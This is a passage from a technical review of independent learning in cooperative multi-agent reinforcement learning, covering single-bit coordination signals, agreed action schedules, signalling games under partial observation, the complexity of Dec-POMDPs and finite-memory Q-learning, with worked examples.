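
The single-bit method of Kiremitci and colleagues gives its agents slightly more than this and reaches the best equilibrium. In each exploration phase, every agent draws a deterministic policy uniformly at random and follows it, with some experimentation. At the end of the phase, each agent estimates Uᵢ, the return from the starting state of the policy it has just tried, and the return from the same state of a best reply to its teammates. It then broadcasts one bit.

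- If Uᵢ falls short of the best reply by more than a tolerance, the agent sends 0, for "discontent".
- Otherwise it sends 1, for "content", with probability ξ^(Cᵢ − Uᵢ), and 0 the rest of the time.

Here ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that all agents share, and Cᵢ is at least as large as any return agent i could get. A higher return therefore makes a "content" signal more likely. When all the bits are 1, each agent adds one to a counter for the policy it just played. After the exploration phases, each agent commits to the policy with the highest count.

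The agents toss their coins independently, so the probability that all of them are content is the product of their individual probabilities. This product is ξ^(C − W) at an equilibrium, where W is the sum of the agents' returns and C is the sum of the Cᵢ, and zero at any other joint policy. Since all joint policies come up equally often, the phases in which all agents are content are distributed over the equilibria in proportion to ξ^(−W). Log-linear learning gives the same exponential form, but here the distribution is over whole policies and no agent sees the others' actions.

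In the door task with a single attempt, ξ = 0.01 and Cᵢ = 1, the summed returns are 1.8 at A,A and 1.2 at B,B.

| Joint policy | Chance that it comes up | Chance that both are content | Unanimous phases per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A,A | 0.25 | 0.398 | 10.0 |
| B,B | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.6 |
| A,B or B,A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A,A is favoured by 0.01^(−0.6), or about 15.8 to 1. After 100 exploration phases with accurate estimates, the agents commit to A,A with about 99.9 per cent probability. With ten agents instead of two, the ratio would be a million to one, but all ten would be content at the optimum only 1 per cent of the time.

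Each agent counts only its own policies, so in the door task with the extra action C, its count for B includes phases at both B,B and B,C, and A leads B by only 7.9 to 1. With ξ = 0.5, A,A would lead each of those pairs by only 1.5 to 1, so B would have the higher count. The regret theorem therefore requires ξ to be smaller than n^(−1/g), where n is the number of equilibria and g is the gap in summed returns between the best and second-best equilibria. With five equilibria and a gap of 0.6, ξ has to be below about 0.07.

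The theorem has three other main conditions. One joint policy must be the unique best equilibrium, no joint policy may lie exactly on the border of the tolerance, and the phases must be long enough for accurate estimates. Expected regret after T steps is then at most

c₁ + c₂ ln T + c₃ ε T,

where ε is the rate of experimentation within phases. The logarithmic part pays for exploration and for the small chance of committing to the wrong policy. The last part grows linearly, because agents that learn while their teammates experiment find the best equilibrium of a slightly altered game. In the door task A,A is best in the altered game too, so this part is really zero. In general the bound on it is weak. For a team of two with γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, it allows a shortfall of 800ε per step, when the summed returns can't exceed 20.

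The theorem's constants are very conservative. For the door task and a horizon of a billion steps, its formula requires about 26,000 exploration phases even if every estimate were perfect, while about 370 would protect equally well against a wrong commitment. The estimates would also have to be accurate to within 0.01.

Like the method of Yongacoglu and colleagues, this one searches through whole policies. Kiremitci and colleagues tested it with three agents, three states and three actions each, which gives 19,683 joint policies. The agents ran a million exploration phases of 200 or 250 steps, and the policies with the highest counts came close to the best available welfare. The agents had different rewards, but if they had shared one reward, a central learner would have needed only 81 joint Q-values.

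A team can use a simpler version of the method. The optimum is the best of all joint policies, not just the best equilibrium, so the agents could skip the comparison with a best reply and the experimentation it requires, which causes the linear term. Different values of ξ would change the weights in the sum of returns but not which joint policy maximizes it, because all the agents' returns are equal.

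Agents that share a clock and a reward don't need the one-bit signals. Each agent can record the average reward in each phase and go back to the policy it was playing in the best one. Because they all receive the same rewards, they all pick the same phase and so restore a joint policy that the team has already played. Long phases make it unlikely that the best average was luck.

### A schedule that replaces observation

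Agents can use the clock and the reward much more efficiently if they agree on a list of joint actions beforehand. Suppose each agent in the door task stores the list A,A; A,B; B,A; B,B with a value for each entry that starts at 0. The agents also agree that on visits 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on to a state, the team plays the next entry on the list. On all other visits it plays the entry with the highest value, or the earlier entry if there is a tie.

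Each agent works out which joint action the rule prescribes and plays its own part. It knows its partner's action without observing it, because the partner ran the same calculation. It then applies the Q-learning update to the joint action. Both agents start with the same table, see the same states and receive the same rewards, so their tables stay identical.

The team now acts as a single learner. Each table entry refers to one fixed joint action, so its reward and transition probabilities never change, and Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem applies to the joint Q-values as long as the team keeps returning to every state. The theorem allows random state changes, and ties are harmless because identical tables and an identical rule always give matching actions. In 10,000 attempts at the door, the agents work through the list 25 times, which lowers the average reward by about 0.005 per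 attempt. On the other attempts, they eventually always play A,A.

*Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2003) proved a stronger result with the same idea. Its agents run R-MAX, which builds a model of the task and treats anything it has not yet tried often enough as if it gave the maximum reward. R-MAX is deterministic, so agents that share an ordering of the joint actions always agree on the next one. For two agents, the average reward comes close to the optimum with high probability, in time polynomial in the size of the game, the required accuracy and the time the average reward takes to approach its long-run value.

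They assume that the agents:

- know that they have a common interest and how many of them there are;
- all run the same algorithm with the same accuracy settings;
- recognise the current state and know the maximum reward in advance;
- can reach any state from any other under every fixed joint policy.

The agents can use different names for their actions as long as they agree on who is agent 1 and who is agent 2, and know how many actions each has. The entry (1, 2) means that agent 1 takes its own first action and agent 2 its own second. If agent 2 lists B first, (1, 2) is A,A, which is worth 0.9. Swapped labels make no difference here, though they ruin the shared random seed in *Kant-Q*.

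Brafman and Tennenholtz's method can also work without an agreed numbering of the agents. Each agent guesses an ordering at random and follows it for a long trial. After many trials, each agent returns to the ordering it used in the trial with the highest average reward. Two agents guess the same ordering half the time, so ten trials almost always include one in which they match. But the method works badly in larger groups. Five agents have 120 possible orderings, and all five would guess the same one only once in about 207 million trials.

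*Learning to Coordinate Using Commitment Sequences in Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (Kapetanakis, Kudenko and Strens, 2005) uses a looser schedule. A commitment sequence is a series of time slots in which an agent commits to repeating one action. If all agents derive their slots from the same rule, the team repeats one joint action in those slots, although no agent knows which one. The rewards in a sequence then come from a single distribution, so their average estimates the value of that joint action.

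An earlier method by Kapetanakis and colleagues coped with large penalties but failed when all rewards were random. In experiments, their new method almost always reached the best joint action in such games, but they give no proof. Each agent needs to know the shared rule but doesn't need a list of its teammates' actions.

### Whether such agents are still independent

Claus and Boutilier divide agents into joint-action learners and independent learners. An agent that follows an agreed schedule fits neither group, because it estimates the value of combinations of actions without seeing what the others do. It meets the strict definition of Jiang and colleagues, since it exchanges nothing with its teammates during or after training. If that is enough to count as independent, Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that independent learners reach near-optimal reward, with a bound on the time needed,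 well before either of the claims to be first that the previous section describes.

But the agents did receive information about each other's actions, before learning began. A designer who installs the same program, list and starting values in every agent has told each one what the others will do in every possible history, so the agents don't need to observe each other's actions. The exploration phases of Arslan and Yüksel also rest on an advance agreement, but it covers only when agents may change their policies, so their agents still have to discover how the others affect the reward.

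The schedule also needs a value for every joint action. The differences in storage are large for ten agents with five actions each.

| Method | What an agent sees or shares beyond the state and its own reward | Values stored per state | Where the theorem ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-Q | the others' actions | 9,765,625 | optimum (most frequent play, with turns) |
| Zhang and colleagues | the others' actions | 9,765,625 for each step of the task | optimum as noise vanishes |
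| Actor-dual-critic | nothing | 11 | approximate equilibrium |
| Single-bit method | common clock, one bit per agent per phase | 5 with Q-learning, plus policy counts | best equilibrium, with bounded regret |
| Agreed schedule with joint Q-learning | common clock, list and rule | 9,765,625 | optimum |

If the table fits in memory, the schedule saves time. Four agents with four actions each and 30 states have 7,680 joint Q-values. Trying each one 200 times takes about 1.5 million steps if the team can visit the states evenly, compared with about six million for the phases of best possible Q-learning. The agents also recover from a lucky run of rewards, because they keep averaging.

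The method is also fragile. A teammate that learns by some other method is a problem, because each entry then mixes the results of several joint actions, as in plain Q-learning. A teammate that always plays B is harmless, because the agent finds that every entry in which it plays A earns 0 and every entry in which it plays B earns 0.6, so it chooses B, its best reply. Even two agents with the right program can end up with different tables if one of them misses a single reward, and they may then act on different entries when two are close in value. They can also act on different entries if they see different states, since each runs the common rule on its own input.

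## A signalling task in which each agent sees only part of the state

An agreed schedule works only while all the agents see the same states, and the other convergence proofs also assume that every agent sees the full state. The door task cannot test that assumption, because both agents always know they are at the start and have nothing to tell each other. A suitable test needs one agent to know something its teammate doesn't.

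### Local observations and local histories

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a stochastic team whose agents share one reward but do not see the state. In state s, agent i receives an observation oᵢ with probability Oᵢ(oᵢ | s).

One observation may give an agent too little information, so its policy can depend on everything it has observed and done. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, define an agent's local history as the sequence of its own observations and actions, ending with the latest observation. A policy gives the probability of each action after each local history. If there are two possible observations and two possible actions, an agent has 524,288 possible histories at the tenth step. In practice, agents keep a shorter summary, which *Risk-seeking conservative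 policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) calls an agent state.

No agent knows which state it is in, so an optimal joint policy is now one that maximises expected reward from the start of the task, averaged over the possible starting states.

### One bit, one signal, one guess

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in 1969. In the simplest one, a fair coin sets a bit to 0 or 1. Agent 1 sees the bit and sends the signal 0 or 1. Agent 2 sees only the signal and guesses the bit. Both agents receive 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The coin is flipped again for each new round.

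Each agent has four deterministic policies. It can copy what it sees, flip it, always choose 0, or always choose 1. The resulting 16 joint policies have the following chances of winning a round.

| | Agent 2 copies | Agent 2 flips | Agent 2 always guesses 0 | Agent 2 always guesses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 copies | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 1 flips | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 1 always sends 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
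| Agent 1 always sends 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two joint policies are optimal, one for each convention about what the signals mean. Four more are equilibria worth only 0.5, in which agent 1 always sends the same signal and agent 2 always makes the same guess. Agent 2 cannot gain by responding to a signal unrelated to the bit, and agent 1 cannot gain by sending an informative signal to an agent that ignores it. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues call such equilibria "babbling" in *Learning to signal*. Unlike at B,B in the door task, an agent that deviates alone from a babbling equilibrium loses nothing.

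### The probabilities an agent sees over its own observations

Suppose each agent treats its latest observation as if it were the state. *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021) describes this as a natural but optimistic idea, because earlier observations can contain information about the hidden state that the latest one lacks. Geng and colleagues derive the probabilities that such an agent experiences. Let d(s) be the share of time that the process spends in state s. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the state is s when agent i observes o is

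μᵢ(s | o) = d(s) Oᵢ(o | s) / Σ d(x) Oᵢ(o | x),

where the sum runs over all states x. The teammates choose their actions from their own observations. If they are in state s and agent i takes action aᵢ, the next state is s′ with probability

P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) Π Oⱼ(oⱼ | s) πⱼ(aⱼ | oⱼ),

where the sum runs over the teammates' observations and actions and the product over the teammates j. Agent i therefore sees its next observation with probability

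Pᵢ(o′ | o, aᵢ) = Σ μᵢ(s | o) P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) Oᵢ(o′ | s′),

summed over s and s′.

If agent i sees the full state, μᵢ puts all its weight on that state, and the formula gives the induced transition probabilities of a stochastic team, which change only with the teammates' current policies. If agent i sees only part of the state, these probabilities also change with μᵢ, which depends on how all the agents, including agent i, have acted in the past.

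The meaning of a signal to agent 2 depends on what agent 1 has learned so far. If agent 1 sends 0 with probability x when the bit is 0 and with probability y when it is 1, then after the signal 0 the bit is 0 with probability x/(x + y). With an experimentation rate of 0.1, this probability is 0.95 if agent 1 copies the bit, 0.5 if it always sends 0, and 0.05 if it flips the bit.

An agent's own past behaviour can change the value of an observation, even when its teammate's policy is fixed. Suppose agent 1 has no memory and, after sending its signal, sees a blank screen until the reward arrives. Agent 2 always copies the signal. With the same experimentation rate, the blank screen is worth 0.95 if agent 1 copies the bit and 0.05 if it flips the bit.

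Even when its teammates' policies are fixed, an agent therefore no longer faces a stationary problem in its observations, and acting greedily on its learned values may not be a best reply. Both signals lead to the same blank screen, so Q-learning gives them the same value for either bit. If sending 0 earns a bonus of 0.01, the memoryless agent learns to value 0 more by that amount for either bit, so it always sends 0. It earns 0.51 per round, while copying the bit would earn 1.005.

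The learned values can still converge if the agent also keeps its policy fixed. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, prove this for a single learner that uses a summary of its past and a penalty that keeps its greedy policy random. Its values converge with probability 1 to those of an artificial problem in which each hidden state is weighted by how often it occurred under the exploration policy. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) finds that the limit depends on the exploration policy in the same way for an agent that remembers its last few observations and actions. When the agent switches to its greedy policy, the hidden states may occur with different frequencies, in which case the values no longer match the agent's expected return.

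An agent that remembers its whole local history avoids the problem. Its own actions are part of the history, so its own policy cancels out of Bayes' rule, and frozen teammates again give it fixed probabilities. But in a task that never restarts, no complete history occurs twice, so the agent never gets a second sample for any entry in its table. In the signalling task, it is enough for agent 1 to remember the bit and its signal until the reward arrives. From here on it does, and each agent has four values to learn. (The calculations leave out the discount for the one-step wait, which would scale all of agent 1's values equally.)

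### Phases of fixed policies

Arslan and Yüksel's proof fails at its first step when each agent sees only part of the state. That step relies on frozen teammates leaving each agent with an ordinary one-agent problem, in which Q-learning finds the agent's best replies. The rest of the argument is less affected, because improvements by one agent at a time still lead a team to an equilibrium.

In the signalling task, the agents' short memories make the first step hold, and the method works as the proof describes. It can still end at a babbling equilibrium. Suppose agent 1's policy is always to send 0 and agent 2's is always to guess 0. Agent 2 learns that both guesses are worth 0.5 after either signal. Agent 1 learns that both signals are worth 0.95 when the bit is 0 and 0.05 when it is 1, because agent 2 guesses 0 on 95 per cent of rounds whichever signal it receives. Each agent therefore finds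 its current policy among its best replies and keeps it.

Chance errors in the value estimates rarely help the agents reach the optimal joint policy. When agent 1 copies or flips, the two guesses differ in value by 1, so the tolerance could be 0.5. In a phase of 100,000 rounds with an experimentation rate of 0.1, agent 2 guesses 1 after the signal 1 only about 250 times. Even so, the estimated value of that guess has a standard error of about 0.03, far below the tolerance.

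If the agents pick their first policies at random and every phase is accurate, they have a 4/16 chance of starting at a babbling equilibrium, where they stay. From each of the other 12 joint policies, inertia and best replies lead them to a convention. For example, if agent 1 copies and agent 2 always guesses 0, agent 1 gains nothing by changing, and agent 2 eventually switches to copying. The team therefore ends at an optimal joint policy with probability 3/4.

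A different tie-breaking rule would change this result. An agent that sometimes chose at random among equally good replies would drift away from babbling without losing expected reward. Once its policy linked the signal to the bit, its teammate's best reply would complete a signalling convention.

### Why the best possible operator values every action at 1

Best possible Q-learning gives an action the highest average reward that any policy of the teammates could produce. Suppose agent 2 hears 0. Guessing 0 has a value of 1 because it always wins if agent 1 sends 0 only when the bit is 0. Guessing 1 also has a value of 1, since agent 1 could instead send 0 only when the bit is 1. The same reasoning applies when agent 2 hears 1, and to both of agent 1's signals. All eight values converge to 1, so neither agent can use them to choose an action.

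If each agent then breaks its ties at random and keeps its choices, the team has a 2/16 chance of settling on a convention, which wins every round, and a 2/16 chance of losing every round. Otherwise it wins half its rounds. On average it wins half the time, the same as random guessing.

The tie arises because each agent sees only part of the state. If agent 2 saw the bit, it would value the right guess at 1 and the wrong one at 0, and agent 1's choice of signal would not matter. But Jiang and Lu's theorem excludes cases with more than one optimal joint policy, so a fair test needs a version with only one. In that version, the reward for a correct guess depends on the bit and the signal.

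| | Signal 0 | Signal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Bit 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The team earns 0.90 per round on average if both agents copy and 0.925 if both flip. Any other joint policy earns at most 0.5, so the optimum is unique. The agents learn the values in the table. Agent 1 prefers to send 0 for bit 0 (1.00 against 0.95) and for bit 1 (0.90 against 0.80). Agent 2 prefers to guess 0 after signal 0 (1.00 against 0.90) and after signal 1 (0.95 against 0.80). So Agent 1 always sends 0, Agent 2 always guesses 0, and the team earns 0.5 per round on average.

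The proof fails at the step that turns correct values into a joint policy. With the full state, all the agents maximise the same joint Q-value at the same state, so their separate choices are compatible. Here they maximise at different observations. Agent 2's value of 1.00 requires agent 1 to send 0 only for bit 0, and its value of 0.95 requires agent 1 to send 1 only for bit 0. No policy meets both requirements, because agent 1 also has to send something when the bit is 1. A teammate that sees the full state can respond differently in every state, so the operator can safely maximise in each state separately.

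The shared random rewards that Jiang and Lu use to break ties run into the same difficulty. The agents could use them here, since agent 2 can infer the bit from its guess and the reward. Suppose each combination of bit and signal has its own small random addition to the reward for a win. Both agents then favour the combination with the largest addition. They form a convention only if the combination with the other bit and the other signal has the second-largest addition, which happens one time in three. Otherwise the team wins half its rounds.

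Jiang and Lu state that their guarantee holds only when each observation corresponds to exactly one state, so that each agent in effect sees the full state under a different name. Agent 2 does not meet this condition because it can hear the same signal after either bit.

They nevertheless tested the neural version on simulated robots in which two agents each controlled some of the joints and saw only their own part of the body. Over four random seeds per task, the method earned more reward or learned faster than the alternatives. These tests compare the methods with each other and don't measure how far any of them is from the best joint policy.

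### A score that still finds a convention

In the algorithm of Yongacoglu and colleagues, each agent remembers its best score and searches when its current score falls short of it. Suppose each agent scores a phase by summing the values of its chosen actions over its own observations instead of over states. With an experimentation rate of 0.1, both agents score 1.9 at either convention, 1.0 at any joint policy that wins half the time, and 0.1 when one copies and the other flips. With a tolerance of 0.2, an agent that remembers a score of 1.9 is therefore satisfied only at a convention.

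If dissatisfied agents always draw a new policy at random, they find one of the two conventions in eight phases on average. If satisfied agents also draw at random with probability 0.001, a team that always stores its best score spends about 98.8 per cent of its phases at a convention. A team that starts by babbling has no better score stored, so it first needs a lucky draw. About once in 1,000 phases, an agent draws an informative policy, and best replies then take the team to a convention.

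No theorem covers this success. The proof uses each state's optimal value as an upper bound on the agents' values there. An observation has no such fixed bound, because its value depends on which hidden states lead to it.

A small change to the task makes the scores misleading. The bit is now 0 in 90 per cent of rounds, and the reward for a correct guess is 1 for bit 0 with signal 0, 0.9 for bit 0 with signal 1, and 0.5 for bit 1 with either signal. The best joint policy is for both agents to copy, with an average reward of 0.95 per round. Always sending 0 and always guessing 0 averages 0.9. When the agents experiment very little, the scores are as follows.

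| Joint policy | Reward per round | Agent 1's score | Agent 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copy | 0.95 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Always send 0, always guess 0 | 0.90 | 1 + 0 = 1.0 | 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 |

Agent 2 scores higher at the worse joint policy. There, the signal 1 arrives only when agent 1 experiments, and guessing 0 after it is usually right, which raises agent 2's score because the score counts this rare signal as much as the common one. Once both agents remember their best scores, agent 1 is satisfied only when both copy, and agent 2 is never satisfied when they do, so the team cannot settle on any joint policy. The average reward per round would rank the joint policies correctly for both agents, but an algorithm that used it would need its own proof.

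Yongacoglu and colleagues call partial observation an important and challenging topic for future research. They also note that engineers have successfully used methods designed for agents that see the full state on problems where agents see only part of it, such as controlling interference in wireless networks. The two versions of the signalling task show that such a method can work on one problem and fail on a very similar one.

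### The remaining proofs

In distributed Q-learning, each agent replaces its stored action in a state only when its highest value there rises. The agents' stored actions match because their highest values rise together. In the signalling task, one agent's highest value can rise when the other's does not. Suppose the team first wins with bit 0 and signal 0, and next with bit 1 and signal 0. The second win is agent 1's first for bit 1, so agent 1 stores signal 0 for bit 1 as well. Agent 2 has already won after hearing 0, so it keeps the guess 0. Agent 1 then sends 0 for both bits, and it never changes its stored actions again because no value can rise above 1.

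If the agents explore uniformly, the four winning combinations of bit and signal first occur in random order. The stored actions form a convention only if the second combination is the opposite of the first, which again has probability one third.

I2Q fails here because it needs all agents to learn the same values for pairs of states, which they can do only if they see the same states. Logit-Q has the agents play a separate small game in each state, but agent 2 doesn't know the bit, so it cannot tell which game it is in. An agreed schedule that picks a joint action from each agent's table fails because the agents look up different entries. The agents could instead agree in advance on a schedule of whole policies, but then they could just as easily agree on a signalling convention.

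### Simple learners that provably succeed

Argiento and colleagues prove that a pair of much simpler independent learners solves this task. Each agent has one urn for each thing it can observe, and each urn starts with one ball for each action. The agent draws a ball at random from the urn for its current observation, takes the matching action and puts the ball back. It adds another ball of the same kind after a win and changes nothing after a loss. With probability 1, the share of rounds won tends to 1, and the agents are equally likely to end at either convention.

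The proof follows the average movement of the urns' contents, which is zero only at the two conventions and on a surface of points where the signal is independent of the bit. Off that surface, the average movement strengthens any existing link between signal and bit, and chance keeps the process from settling on the surface. Under the phase method, agent 2 can learn nothing at a babbling equilibrium, because agent 1's basic policy makes its signal exactly independent of the bit. The urns, however, almost always contain a slight imbalance, which the agents amplify.

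Skyrms (2014), in *Learning to Signal with Two Kinds of Trial and Error*, proves the same result for a rule called probe and adjust. An agent normally repeats what it last did after the same observation, but occasionally one agent tries something else. It keeps the new action if the payoff is higher than last time, goes back if it is lower, and tosses a coin if the two are equal. The coin toss lets the agents leave babbling. The two conventions are the only joint policies they can never leave, because any single change there turns a win into a loss. The agents can reach a convention from every other joint policy, so they eventually reach one with probability 1.

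Neither urn learning nor probe and adjust solves the general problem. In the door task, urn learners can settle on B,B if a run of early wins fills both urns with B. Probe and adjust compares single payoffs, so bad luck can make an agent abandon a good action. If probes are rare, the team spends about 76 per cent of its time at A,A, 16 per cent at B,B and 8 per cent at a mismatch.

The urn result also depends on the size of the signalling task. With three or more equally likely states, and as many signals and guesses, the signals in some equilibria carry only part of the information about the state. Skyrms reports that the urn learners can then end at either a perfect code or one of these partial ones, a result from work that includes *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011). In simulations by Barrett that Skyrms cites, the share of runs at a partial code after a million rounds was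 9.6 per cent with three states, 21.9 per cent with four and 59.4 per cent with eight. Probe and adjust still reaches a perfect code with probability 1 in these larger games, as long as only one agent probes at a time.

### Whether undecidability excuses the gap

Jiang and Lu answer the objection about partial observation by pointing out that optimal planning in partially observable problems is undecidable, as Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999. They conclude that the missing guarantee is not a limitation of their method.

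The reply is right that no learner can have a guarantee for every such problem, but that doesn't explain the failure here. The signalling task lasts one round and has 16 joint policies, so a four-by-four table shows which are best. Two simple rules provably learn it from local observations and a shared reward. Best possible Q-learning fails even in the version with a single optimum, with exact expected values and unlimited time, because it maximises separately over responses that one teammate cannot combine.

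## What can be proved when agents see only part of the state

The undecidability theorem that Jiang and Lu cite has less bearing on learning than their reply suggests. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) studied a single agent that has only uncertain information about the state and may act forever. They proved that no program can correctly decide, for every such problem and threshold, whether some plan does better than the threshold. This holds whether plans are judged by success probability, average reward or discounted reward.

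With discounting, a program can still compute the optimum to any chosen accuracy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, all rewards after step 44 are together worth less than 0.1, so the program can compare all policies for the first 44 steps and ignore the rest. It fails to settle how the optimum compares with the threshold only when the two are equal, because no finite accuracy can then separate them. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, therefore extend the undecidability result to approximate answers only for undiscounted objectives. For teams, *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a method that comes within any chosen ε of the optimum in finite time.

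### How hard the optimum is to compute

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues prove a theorem in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) about how hard it is computationally to decide whether any joint policy for a Dec-POMDP earns at least a target K. The inputs are a complete description of the Dec-POMDP, K, and a number of steps smaller than the number of states.

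| Who acts | What they see | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | the state | P-complete |
| One controller | partial observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents | their own partial observations | NEXP-complete |
| Two or more agents | their own partial observations, which together reveal the state | NEXP-complete |

A computer can solve problems in P in polynomial time and problems in PSPACE with a polynomial amount of memory. For problems in NEXP, it can check a guessed solution in exponential time. A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class. Since P and NEXP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every problem in the last two rows. A team whose agents all see the full state belongs in the first row, because one controller could choose every agent's action.

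The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to cover an n × n board with tiles so that neighbouring tiles fit. Because n is written in binary, a very short description can specify a million-by-million board. Each agent receives the position of one random square, bit by bit, and then chooses a tile for it. The agents avoid a loss only if their answers always come from the same valid tiling. Neither knows which square the other was given, so each agent's answer for one square has to fit its partner's answers for all the others. An agent that sees only part of the state has the same difficulty in the signalling task, where its choices after different observations have to fit together.

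Some special cases are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem drops to NP-complete when no agent's actions affect another's state or observations and the observations together reveal the state. But occasional communication does not make the problem easier in the worst case, according to *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026). *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* notes that even approximate solutions are hard to find.

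Both theorems are about computing an answer from a known model, but they still matter for learners because anyone who has the model can simulate the learners. If simulated learners reliably found the optimum in polynomial time, they would solve the NEXP-complete problems far faster than complexity theorists believe possible. But neither theorem rules out learners that eventually find the optimum if the agents choose from a finite set of policies, because a program could then calculate the value of every joint policy in the set and pick the best.

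A planner that needs a quick answer can settle for an equilibrium. The risk-seeking method uses the known model to improve one agent's policy at a time, and reaches an equilibrium in time polynomial in the model's size. To find a better equilibrium, it first maximises the average of e^(λ × reward) instead of the average reward, which gives more weight to high rewards, and then lowers λ. In its worked example, the reward is 2 if both agents choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second and −10 if they choose differently. If both agents start by playing the first action 90 per cent of the time, ordinary best replies lead to a reward of 2, while starting with any λ above about 0.55 leads to 6.

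The change makes no difference in the door task, where each attempt gives a reward of 1 or 0. If an action succeeds with probability q, the new average is 1 + q(e^λ − 1), which rises with q. The agents therefore rank A and B as before, and a team playing B,B continues to do so.

### Searching a finite set of policies

An agent with limited memory chooses its action and its next memory state from its latest observation and its current memory state. With Y observations, Z memory states and A actions, it has (AZ)^(YZ) deterministic policies. The table uses two observations and two actions.

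| Memory states | Policies per agent | Joint policies of two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 46,656 | 2.2 billion |
| 4 | 16.8 million | 280 trillion |

The random search of Yongacoglu and colleagues uses scores that can misrank joint policies when agents see only part of the state. An agent could instead measure the average reward of each phase, without experimenting during the phase. What follows is an inference from their proof, not a theorem they state.

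While every agent keeps its short-memory policy fixed, the state and the agents' memories together form a finite Markov chain. If the task restarts regularly, or if the chain always ends up in the same set of recurring states, each joint policy's average reward over a phase approaches a fixed number as the phase gets longer. All agents receive the same rewards and compute the same average, so the best joint policy gives every agent its best score. The original score required a separate proof of this. Because there are finitely many joint policies, a gap separates the best from the rest, and long enough phases make the averages accurate enough to detect it. The earlier Markov chain argument then applies, and in the long run the agents play an optimal joint policy from the set with probability at least 1 − ε.

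The agents still need a common clock. If they have one, they could also go back to the policies of their best phase, as agents that see the full state can.

Time is again the main drawback. If one joint policy out of 2.2 billion is optimal, random search needs about 2.2 billion phases to find it. The search is somewhat shorter because many policies in the table behave identically, for instance because they never use some of their memory. Making better use of the observations requires more memory, and the number of policies grows faster than exponentially as memory is added. Given the theorem of Bernstein and colleagues, no general method is likely to avoid this kind of growth.

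The best deterministic policy in the set may also be worse than one that chooses actions at random. Suppose an agent without memory can be in either of two rooms that look the same. Action a opens the door of one room and action b opens the door of the other. An agent that always takes the same action never gets out of one of the rooms, while one that tosses a coin gets out of either room in two attempts on average.

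### A window of recent observations

Q-learning can find good short-memory policies without trying each one, at least for a single agent. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs and Near Optimality*, treat the last N + 1 observations and the last N actions as if they were the state, and apply the ordinary update to these windows. They assume that:

- the agent explores with a fixed policy and tries every action after every window infinitely often;
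- under that policy, the hidden state has a single long-run distribution;
- the step sizes make each estimate a plain average of its targets.

The usual conditions on step sizes do not guarantee that the estimates reflect every value of the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state alternates between two values, and the step size is zero at every other step. The step sizes can still satisfy the usual conditions and the estimates can converge, but they reflect only one of the two values.

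Under these assumptions, the Q-values converge with probability 1. The limit belongs to an artificial problem in which the agent, at every step, forgets what it knew before the window and assumes that the hidden state then followed its long-run distribution. The learned policy is nearly optimal if the observations in the window soon correct this false starting point. Kara and Yüksel measure how soon with

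α = (1 − δ(T)) × (2 − δ(O)).

Here δ(T) is Dobrushin's coefficient for the next-state probabilities, meaning their smallest overlap between any two states under any one action, and δ(O) is the same for the observation probabilities. If α is below 1 and the agent can reach every state from every other, the expected loss compared with the best policy of any memory is at most

4r αᴺ / (1 − γ)²,

where r is the largest absolute reward and the agent counts rewards only once its first window is full.

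One of their numerical examples has two hidden states, observations that are correct 70 per cent of the time, and γ = 0.8. The overlaps are 0.5 and 0.6, so α = 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. With costs of up to 4 per step, the bound is 400 × 0.7ᴺ, while the total discounted costs of any two policies differ by at most 20. The bound is therefore uninformative until N = 9, and it guarantees a loss below 1 only from N = 17, when there are 34 billion possible windows. The error in their simulations already fell with windows of one and two steps, so the bound is pessimistic.

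*Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) extends the method to continuous observations by sorting them into a finite number of bins. Kara and Yüksel list the multi-agent case as a goal for future work.

Part of that extension is straightforward. If the teammates keep fixed policies with finite memory during an exploration phase, a learning agent faces a one-agent problem whose hidden state includes its teammates' memories. The theorem applies if α is below 1. But if a teammate permanently stores its first observation, the hidden state always depends on where it started, so δ(T) is 0 and α is at least 1. Even when α is below 1, longer phases don't remove the error from the short window. Arslan and Yüksel's proof needs errors smaller than the gaps between action values, so the agents would also need a window long enough to bring the error below those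 gaps.

### Equilibria in the agents' own estimates

If each agent's learned values differ from its true returns, agents that act on them may settle on a joint policy that is not an equilibrium. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022), in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, define the outcome in terms of these learned values. In a mean-field game, each agent has a local state, and other agents affect it only through the share of agents in each local state. Each agent sees its own local state and perhaps some information about these shares, and it learns as if what it sees were the full state.

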